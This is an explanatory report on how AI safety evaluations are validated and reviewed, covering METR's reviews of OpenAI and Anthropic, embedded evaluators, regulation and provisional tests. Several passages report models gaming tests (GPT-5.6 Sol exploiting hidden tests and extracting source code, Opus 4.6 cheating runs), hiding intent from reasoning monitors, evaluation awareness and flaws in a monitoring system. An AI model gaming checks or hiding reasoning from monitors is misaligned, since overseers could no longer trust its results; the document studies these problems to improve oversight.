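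Shared faults greatly reduce this benefit. Suppose each test still misses half of dangerous models, but a quarter of the time a common fault makes all four miss together. If all four tests then find no danger, there is a 4.2 percent chance that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview couldn't transform AI research may have this problem. The officer's judgement, the two surveys and the examples of the model's mistakes all came from inside the company, and Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate the model's limits. A more objective measure, Anthropic's index of model capability, was less reassuring. The index combines hundreds of benchmarks, and it was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the acceleration to human research, but admitted that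 this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

Outside testers provided some independent support. On an unpublished research task, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights but judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic may well have been right, but if its staff had underestimated what the model could do, the officer's judgement and both surveys would probably have been wrong in the same direction.

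## Who outside the developer reviews its tests?

A few outside organisations review developers' tests, mostly those for catastrophic risks. METR, the nonprofit that produced the time horizons, has published most of the detailed reviews. None of the reviews described below covers everyday categories such as self-harm or controlled substances.

"Third-party evaluation" can mean that an outsider runs its own tests on a model, checks the methods behind the developer's tests, or checks whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion.

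METR ran its own tests on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and estimated its 50 percent time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This gave the public a second measurement of the model, but it is weak evidence about the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

An outside reviewer needs the developer's data, prompts and transcripts to check its methods, but may never use the finished model. Checking a conclusion requires the whole argument, including evidence the developer hasn't published. The two checks can give different results, because a well-made test may not support the claim a developer bases on it, and a developer may reach the right conclusion from inadequate evidence.

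### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

The best-documented check of methods took place in 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Because the model is open-weight, anyone can download it and train it further, and OpenAI can't take it back. OpenAI therefore tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its researchers trained models to do better at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, then tested whether gpt-oss-120b reached the High level in OpenAI's safety framework.

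METR (2025) and other outside reviewers examined this method. They received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, an older model given the same treatment. They then questioned the researchers. OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the experiments or add new ones, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

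METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight: five of the seven on bringing out the model's capabilities, two of the six on additional tests, and one of the three requests for information. It did not implement the only recommendation on safeguards. OpenAI counts nine, possibly because it includes a request that METR considers only partly met. In an appendix to the model card, OpenAI lists the recommendations it implemented and those it did not adopt.

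One of METR's recommendations was to run extra checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so a fault in ProtocolQA could affect whether a later model counted as High. In describing OpenAI's response, METR reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI had fixed it and rerun all the models.

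OpenAI disclosed less about what score would have led it to rate the model High. It first described the decision as a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it had registered them. Setting a threshold in advance prevents a developer from choosing one after seeing the results, but outsiders can confirm that it was set in advance only if someone else holds a copy. METR suggests giving outside reviewers the thresholds before the tests begin.

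This review came early enough to affect the release. OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the advice, and METR's recommendations also went to the Safety Advisory Group. No public evidence shows that the recommendations changed the release decision. The 14-day limit probably favoured improving existing tests over creating new ones, which take longer to build and validate.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

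Anthropic's risk reports present the company's arguments that catastrophic risk from its models is low. METR reviewed three of these arguments between August 2025 and April 2026. It agreed with the main conclusion each time, but it also found mistakes and gaps in the evidence.

The first concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR received the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic review of it, sample data from the alignment tests, and written and spoken answers to questions.

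METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR needed to rely on. One was that training hadn't rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look harmless. If it had, the model might have learned to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning, and tests that search the reasoning for them would miss them. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider who only reran the tests would probably not have discovered this.

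METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It managed to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak check. If 10 percent of suitable employees knew about a problem and would mention it, METR would need to interview 29 of them, chosen at random, to have a 95 percent chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95).

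Anthropic revised the report in response to other criticisms. An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues and the final one listed 12, though some of the 12 were new. METR still thought Anthropic was overconfident about the effects of evaluation awareness.

METR raised the same objection in the next review, which covered sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. The review began on 11 February 2026, and METR sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. In the full review, METR (2026) argued that the model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios in Anthropic's alignment tests, and that good results were not very informative without evidence on how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour.

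Private access helped METR judge individual tests. Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in the experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments, and readers who saw only the published score couldn't have made either adjustment.

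METR could also use results from its own tests. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it warns that the infrastructure and the checks for cheating differed between the models. These runs still gave reason to doubt that Anthropic's alignment tests had found every kind of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's revised report resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. It is sensible to consider that record when judging a model already in use, but the record didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the evidence before release was good enough.

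The third review covered whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of this were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found a basic flaw in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer. Anthropic could then have reported a unanimous result, even though 40 percent is far too high to support a claim of very low risk.

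Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer than the rest, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it received only summaries of the conversations. METR also thought the wording might encourage reassuring answers, because one heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

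METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the company's claim of very low risk. METR accepted the claim anyway because of its own evaluations and because there were no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research during months of public use. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 percent, which would take Anthropic very little effort.

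The review started in March and METR published it in May, also too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. The review led METR to expect a corrected report from Anthropic. METR reviewed both the original and the expected correction, and recommended that people read its review of the original. This preserves a record of the mistake as well as the correction.

Outside reviews of these reports haven't been automatic. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter article about the August 2026 edition, that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review but hadn't done so.

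### Evaluators inside the company

During 2026 developers began to give outside evaluators access closer to what employees have. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had to work on OpenAI's devices on its premises. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this.

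METR's next, larger project at Anthropic investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a question Anthropic had answered for Mythos Preview partly with staff surveys. Over about 11 weeks, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI assistance had caused much of the change.

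This may affect a decision under Anthropic's own framework. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. At the low end, the change would be modest. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate company analysis covering where Anthropic stood against its policy.

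METR's assessment doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong in April to judge that Mythos Preview had not doubled the pace of progress. METR studied a later period that included newer, unreleased models, and its estimate covers all causes of faster progress. But METR used internal benchmark scores as well as interviews, so its assessment depended less on employees' beliefs about their own productivity.

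In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

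OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, subject to limits on access and resources that it agreed with OpenAI.

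Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It studies models' internal workings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of its findings. The fourth organisation is Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The terms support this criticism, because each evaluator gets the access that OpenAI considers necessary for a particular assessment, and so may never see a test outside that assessment that nobody has thought to question.

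### Claude as a reviewer

Anthropic has also used its own models as reviewers. The Opus 5 system card includes Claude's review of the card's alignment assessment. In a similar review of the Opus 4.7 card, a model compared a draft with internal Slack discussions.

A model is well suited to part of this work because it can read thousands of messages, find a concern that an engineer raised but the draft omits, and point to the message. Staff can then check the finding, so a valid criticism is useful even if the model is untrustworthy. If Anthropic publishes the model's comments unedited, readers also learn about objections the company might have preferred to leave out.

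A favourable review is much weaker evidence. The model can compare the draft only with material that Anthropic selects. It can't detect that a test was never run, or that an employee raised a concern in a meeting, unless a document mentions it. It could have considered the incidents that later raised Opus 5's risk estimate only if the material included them.

Shared blind spots are as much of a problem when a model reviews tests as when related models write and grade them. If the alignment tests missed a tendency to hide mistakes and the reviewing model has the same tendency, its approval will be least reliable when the tests most need review. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR recommended using several different language models for important checks, ideally with people verifying the results.

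Anthropic could measure how well a model proofreads a draft by planting errors in it. It might remove a known concern, exaggerate a result or change a denominator, and see whether the model notices. Even if the model caught 20 out of 20 planted errors, its true miss rate for errors of that kind could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This would help validate the model as a proofreader, but it wouldn't make the review independent.

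### What laws and standards require

The rules emphasize disclosure more than validity. The main exception is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits developers to rigorous evaluations of models that pose systemic risks. These evaluations must have internal validity (the result doesn't come from a flawed method), external validity (the result holds outside the test setting) and reproducibility (repeating the test with the same data, code and conditions gives consistent results).

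A developer who takes these requirements seriously would have to do much of the work described in earlier sections, such as checking graders and comparing tests with real use. But the Code sets no minimum score for any of this work. It also concentrates on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it probably doesn't cover a new test category about drug doses.

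The Code generally expects independent external evaluators as well, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator. It calls for evaluators to have appropriate access but doesn't explain what that means. Developers send the details to the EU's AI Office, while the public may get only a summary. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. The European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

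The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. It covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the evaluator's purpose, run it properly, and analyse and report the results. The guidance is closer to a practical manual for test quality than anything in the state laws, but it is voluntary.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to use valid tests, publish their full methods or involve outside evaluators. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore break the law by presenting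 a result as sound when it knew the test was broken, but probably not by using a weak test in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for a third party to replicate their tests. Those records would have been more useful to a reviewer than a summary. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, which relies on published frameworks and reports.

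Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which SB 53 does not require. How much an audit improves tests depends on the auditor's task. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework would look for evidence that the promised tests took place. They could approve a company that ran every test on schedule but used a grader that missed half the failures. To find the grader's errors, an auditor would need technical expertise and permission to relabel a sample of responses.

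The commitments of September 2026 are voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged to do the same. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. These promises have already led to the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI. They don't set a standard for the tests, and a company that breaks its promises faces criticism but no legal penalty.

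### Independence, access and secrecy

METR doesn't charge for its evaluations. It says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that companies have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. METR also can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but a reviewer that depends on a company for access still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

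The company's control over publication is easier to observe. The terms have varied a good deal:

| Review | Developer's control over publication | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss methods | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR removed one reference to a confidential draft |
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication | No changes |
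| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Anthropic could veto publication or redact text | METR reworded one minor issue |
| METR on automated research | Anthropic could veto publication or redact text | No redactions |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Only a broad summary was public, and OpenAI could redact it | The evaluators couldn't disclose any redactions |
| METR on acceleration at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

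A developer's veto over publication can bias the public record even if the developer never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to get it published. Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR could say throughout that a review was under way. This was a partial safeguard, because readers would have noticed if a veto had kept the review from appearing. METR did publish its finding that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, which suggests the veto didn't prevent serious criticism. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

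When outside reviewers get more access, the public can end up with less evidence to examine. The 2025 sabotage review needed no changes before publication. In the acceleration assessment, METR saw unreleased models' benchmark scores and other sensitive data, much of which Anthropic withheld from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see how far the conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

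McCandlish defends the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers accelerate. The second reason is serious, since publishing details that speed up AI development could increase the risk under study. But it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's interpretation without revealing the details to competitors.

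Outside reviews can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The subject may have made this easier, because describing how a company supervises its agents probably reveals less about how to build better agents.

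Apollo's terms with OpenAI address several of these problems. OpenAI may redact confidential information but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep an employee's well-founded doubt about a test out of the report, and hearing such doubts is one of the main reasons to embed an evaluator.

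## How should developers handle a provisional test?

Developers should write down what a provisional test is for before they see its results. If a result influences a release, they should publish it and clearly state the test's status. A worrying result can be a good reason to delay a release, but a reassuring one shouldn't be enough to permit it. Researchers have proposed in detail how to report, change and retire tests. Their proposals give less detail on how much a test should count in a release decision, so the advice on that question relies more on inference.

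### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that is a good example of how to report a doubtful result. METR had used the same set of software tasks since January, but this model cheated on them more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In some tasks, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

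METR calculated the model's 50 percent time horizon in three ways, depending on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Each way of scoring cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them all as failures can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for tasks it never solved. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

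METR did not consider any of the three time-horizon numbers a robust measurement, so it judged the model's risk from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it didn't meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. To help readers judge how far to trust its report, METR also disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

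So an established test can become provisional again. METR had checked and corrected this test, but then a new model behaved in a way the scoring didn't account for. A developer should reconsider a test's status for each new model.

### Publishing now or waiting for review

One reason to hold back an unvalidated result is that people may repeat the number without its warning. In METR's case, at least two news reports kept the warning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the results to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. A month after the evaluation, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the problem in its headline. Two articles are thin evidence, and METR had made the warning hard to drop by publishing three incompatible numbers.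 A single number labelled "experimental" is easier to quote without its label, as happened in the abstract of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card.

Publishing a provisional test early lets outsiders find faults, as OpenZeppelin did within 12 days of EVMbench's release. It also prevents a developer from waiting to publish until its scores improve.

A sensible rule is to publish any result that influenced a release, because readers can't judge the decision without it. If a result didn't influence a release, the developer can reasonably try the test internally first. The developer should set a limit in advance, such as two releases, after which it either publishes the results or announces that it has dropped the test.

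Good records would let a reviewer check what happened during that trial. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for teams that deploy language models in high-stakes fields, calls for a versioned record of each round of testing, including rounds that end without a release. Each record contains the configuration, the scores and the resulting decision. If a developer publishes only the fifth version of a test, a reviewer can use these records to find out what happened to the first four.

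Full validation may also take longer than a model stays current. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best one then available on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That lag is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it is growing by about 4 points a year. However, the median lag was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave their test dates and used a model with an index score. Researchers also often chose a cheaper model when a stronger one was available, so slow review can't explain the whole lag.

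When a new model replaces an old one, the old model's score becomes outdated, but the test's definition, the check of each item and the outside review remain useful. Because the new model may fail in new ways, the developer mainly has to check the grader again. It can therefore do the quick checks before the first release and the slower ones over the following months. Even an established test takes time to run properly. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in a time horizon evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review suspected cheating.

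### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

A developer who labels a test "provisional" only after seeing a bad result can use the label to dismiss that result. The best protection is to write down the test's status, its purpose and what each possible score would mean before running it.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They think they could easily extend it to other fields. Under this standard, a developer should state which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before or after the test. If a test isn't central to the safety assessment, the developer should say so.

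In one hypothetical example, a developer registers a threshold with an outside party for a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The threshold is 60 percent, the score of science students without specialist training. A model that scores lower probably lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and leads to more testing.

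STREAM also asks what evidence would show that the developer's conclusions were wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether staff had any notable disagreements about the results. These questions are especially useful for a new test, because its makers have had little time to learn what its scores mean.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess only the reporting of a test, so a good score doesn't mean that the test is valid. For example, a developer that hasn't compared its model grader with anything can get full credit for the criterion on such comparisons by saying so and briefly explaining why. This suits provisional tests because it rewards developers for disclosing a weakness, but readers still have to decide how serious it is.

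Even careful evaluators can find it difficult to decide in advance what a result would mean. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had detected undesirable behaviour and OpenAI had reported it. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. That concern is reasonable, but it means a lower cheating rate wouldn't clearly be good news. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model was cheating less or hiding it better.

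### Delaying or permitting a release

A provisional test can reasonably delay a release because people can check the failures it reports. If a grader fails 36 responses, experts can read them in a day and decide whether the failures are real. Checking a passing result is much harder, because the experts would have to look for harmful behaviour that the test missed.

The developer can limit the harm from false alarms by putting a time limit on the first delay. For example, an alarm might stop the launch for five working days while experts from outside the launch team review the failures. If the failures are serious, the developer delays the launch until it has fixed the model or added safeguards. If they aren't, it decides whether to launch based on its other evidence and records a false alarm. Over several releases, these records would help it estimate how often the test is wrong.

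If only alarms count, however, a developer has a reason not to write new tests. Take the unvalidated test with few false alarms from the earlier calculation, which misses half of dangerous models and flags 10 percent of safe ones. If the model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance of an alarm is

$$0.10\times 0.50+0.90\times 0.10=0.14$$

A developer faces a 14 percent chance of a delay only if it writes the test, although its model is just as likely to be dangerous if it doesn't.

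For a severe and plausible risk, the developer could apply safeguards by default until it has good evidence that the model doesn't need them. Skipping the test would then leave the safeguards in place, and the developer could remove them only by writing and validating a test. Anthropic's decision to treat Opus 5 as having crossed its CB-1 threshold follows a similar principle.

This works less well for everyday categories, where strict safeguards could block many legitimate questions. For those categories, a developer could publish a list of known risks for which it has no validated test. The list wouldn't force anyone to write a test, but it would stop a developer from looking safer because it had tested for fewer risks.

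### Changing a test without losing the comparison

METR's move to its current set of time horizon tasks shows how to revise a test openly. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It labelled the new version 1.1 and published the old and new estimates side by side. The estimated time horizon rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so the revision also affected conclusions about the pace of progress. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

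METR had also switched to different software for running the tasks. It tested five models on the old tasks in both the old and new software and found that the switch accounted for a relatively small share of the change.

Rerunning every old model may be impossible. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models because the others were no longer available, needed major changes to the harness, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. A developer can prepare by keeping a few older models available as reference points.

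*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends putting the version number next to a benchmark's name wherever anyone refers to it. If an old report omits the version number, readers can assume that any test run before the date of a change used the previous version.

Some projects also have formal rules for approving changes. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a specification for recording evaluations of AI agents, requires a written proposal, at least 14 days of public comment and the maintainers' approval before anyone changes the meaning of its terms. This process would often be too slow for a repair just before launch, but it could work for scheduled revisions.

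The same project tests its own checking software by planting 31 defects in a valid record and requiring the software to catch every one. A developer could test graders similarly, by keeping a few hundred expert-labelled responses and trying each new grader on them before using it.

When auditors find faulty items, the developer should report scores on both the full set and the cleaned one, as *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends. The paper also points out that OpenAI published its finding about SWE-Bench Pro without labels for individual tasks. With those labels and a model's result on each task, outsiders could calculate the model's exact score on the sound tasks.

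Cleaning also lets a developer discard the items its new model fails. To prevent this, the people who judge the items shouldn't know which responses came from that model, and the developer should report scores from before and after cleaning for every model it compares.

Finally, developers should keep a public log of corrections for each test. METR keeps one on its time horizon page, but in the entry for 3 March 2026 it wrote only that it "corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements". Readers have to look elsewhere for the size of the correction. A more useful entry would include the old and new scores, the affected models, and any earlier claim that no longer holds.

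### What to publish besides the score

Much of the evidence about a test is in the results for individual items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score whenever this is legal and ethical. Evaluators already produce this data when they run a benchmark, but routinely discard it after calculating an average. The paper's repository, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. A shared collection is valuable because checking whether an item separates stronger models from weaker ones requires results from many models, and a developer may have run a new test only on its own models.

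Publishing the items risks contamination. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing each item's result under a code, without the item's text. Outsiders could then calculate margins of error and compare models item by item, though they couldn't spot a badly written prompt or a wrong grade. The developer could publish the text after retiring the test.

Even if a test is secret, the developer's own staff could train on its items, so the developer also has to keep it away from the people who train the model. If the developer uses failures from the test to improve a model, it needs new prompts to find out whether the improvement extends beyond the test items.

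Some test items are too dangerous to publish. STREAM allows developers to redact them if they give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in their report. They should still publish a redacted example that shows how difficult the test is. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already give outside organisations many details of their evaluations. The public has to trust the reviewer, but someone outside the company has seen the test.

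*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public system that gathers such information in one place. Each card links a score to the benchmark's documentation, the test settings and the organisation that reported the score. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The median benchmark had only 10.7 percent of the information a card is meant to include.

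The fields for a plan registered in advance and for a benchmark's current status, such as active or retired, were empty in every case. Developers may still make such plans without recording them there. The status field is also filled in only when developers volunteer the information, so the blanks mainly show that nobody had used it.

Reuel and colleagues don't grade developers or set a minimum standard. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the cards, describes each empty field as "a claim not made". Jan Batzner, who works on the project, predicts in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that reporting practices will shift once the community sets a new standard. But people have often ignored earlier documentation forms, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, so the team fills in most of the cards automatically, though this can't recover settings that a developer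 never published.

Ganhotra would go further and require an audit trail for any published leaderboard score. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the makers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. He would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported that the model scored 73.1 percent on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5 for GPT-5.4, but it didn't describe the benchmark's contents or how anyone had checked it. OpenAI could publish an audit trail without revealing the tasks.

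### Promoting and retiring a test

A developer should promote a provisional test for a particular use, such as comparing models. Before using the test as evidence that a model is safe, the developer also needs to know how often it misses real problems. One way to find out is to run the test on models the developer has trained to misbehave, including some whose failures are subtle.

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire a benchmark:

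- Models score close to the maximum.
- Test material has leaked into training data.
- An unbalanced set of items lets models score well without the skill.
- Too many labels are wrong.
- The task is no longer relevant.
- The benchmark rests on assumptions that no longer hold.
- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

Numerical limits are deliberately left open, so each developer has to choose its own, preferably when it creates the test. Some faults require retiring only part of a test. Wrong labels or leaked items may be repairable, but an irrelevant task usually isn't. In either case, the maintainers should publish the reason, a timetable, any replacement, and advice on interpreting old scores.

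METR has in effect retired its time horizon tasks for the strongest models, though they can still measure weaker ones. It released the expanded set on 29 January 2026, and METR (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated in its February progress report. In March, METR (2026) warned that results become more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models approach the limit of its tasks. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had no harder set ready when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer should start work on a replacement well before models approach the limit of its current test.

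Deciding who should choose when to retire a benchmark is harder. A benchmark's makers know it best, but San Joaquin and colleagues warn that the makers may want to protect their earlier work. AI companies have little reason to retire a benchmark on which their models do well. For public benchmarks, San Joaquin and colleagues propose letting governments, industry bodies or public-interest groups publish lists of retired tests, with an appeals process for the makers. They suggest that the EU's AI Office could publish such a list for safety tests and require companies to update their model cards.

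Outsiders can't help decide the status of a test they don't know exists. Inside a company, the test's makers could propose changing its status, and a group with no responsibility for the launch date could approve the change. That group should give its reasons in writing so that an outside evaluator can later check whether the company retired tests because they were faulty or because the results were inconvenient.

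### An invented test from first run to retirement

Imagine a developer that wants to know whether its model will help someone secretly track another adult. Staff write 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, such as a question from someone who suspects there is a tracker in their own car. The label changes as the developer learns more about the test:

| Stage | Version | Label |
|---|---|---|
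| First internal run | 0.1 | In development. Use only to find failures. Nobody has checked the grader. A failure rate above 10% starts an expert review. A lower rate is not evidence of safety. |
| First public result | 0.2 | Provisional. Our experts have checked the grader, but nobody outside the company has reviewed the test. An earlier result delayed this release by two weeks. Do not compare with version 0.1. |
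| After outside review | 1.0 | Validated for comparing models in English. Not suitable for showing that rare failures are absent. |
| After a correction | 1.1 | Version 1.0 counted interrupted responses as refusals. Failure rates are up to 2 points higher in this version. Rankings have not changed. |
| Retirement | 1.1 | Retired because recent models pass almost every prompt. Old scores remain useful for comparing older models. We do not yet have a replacement. |

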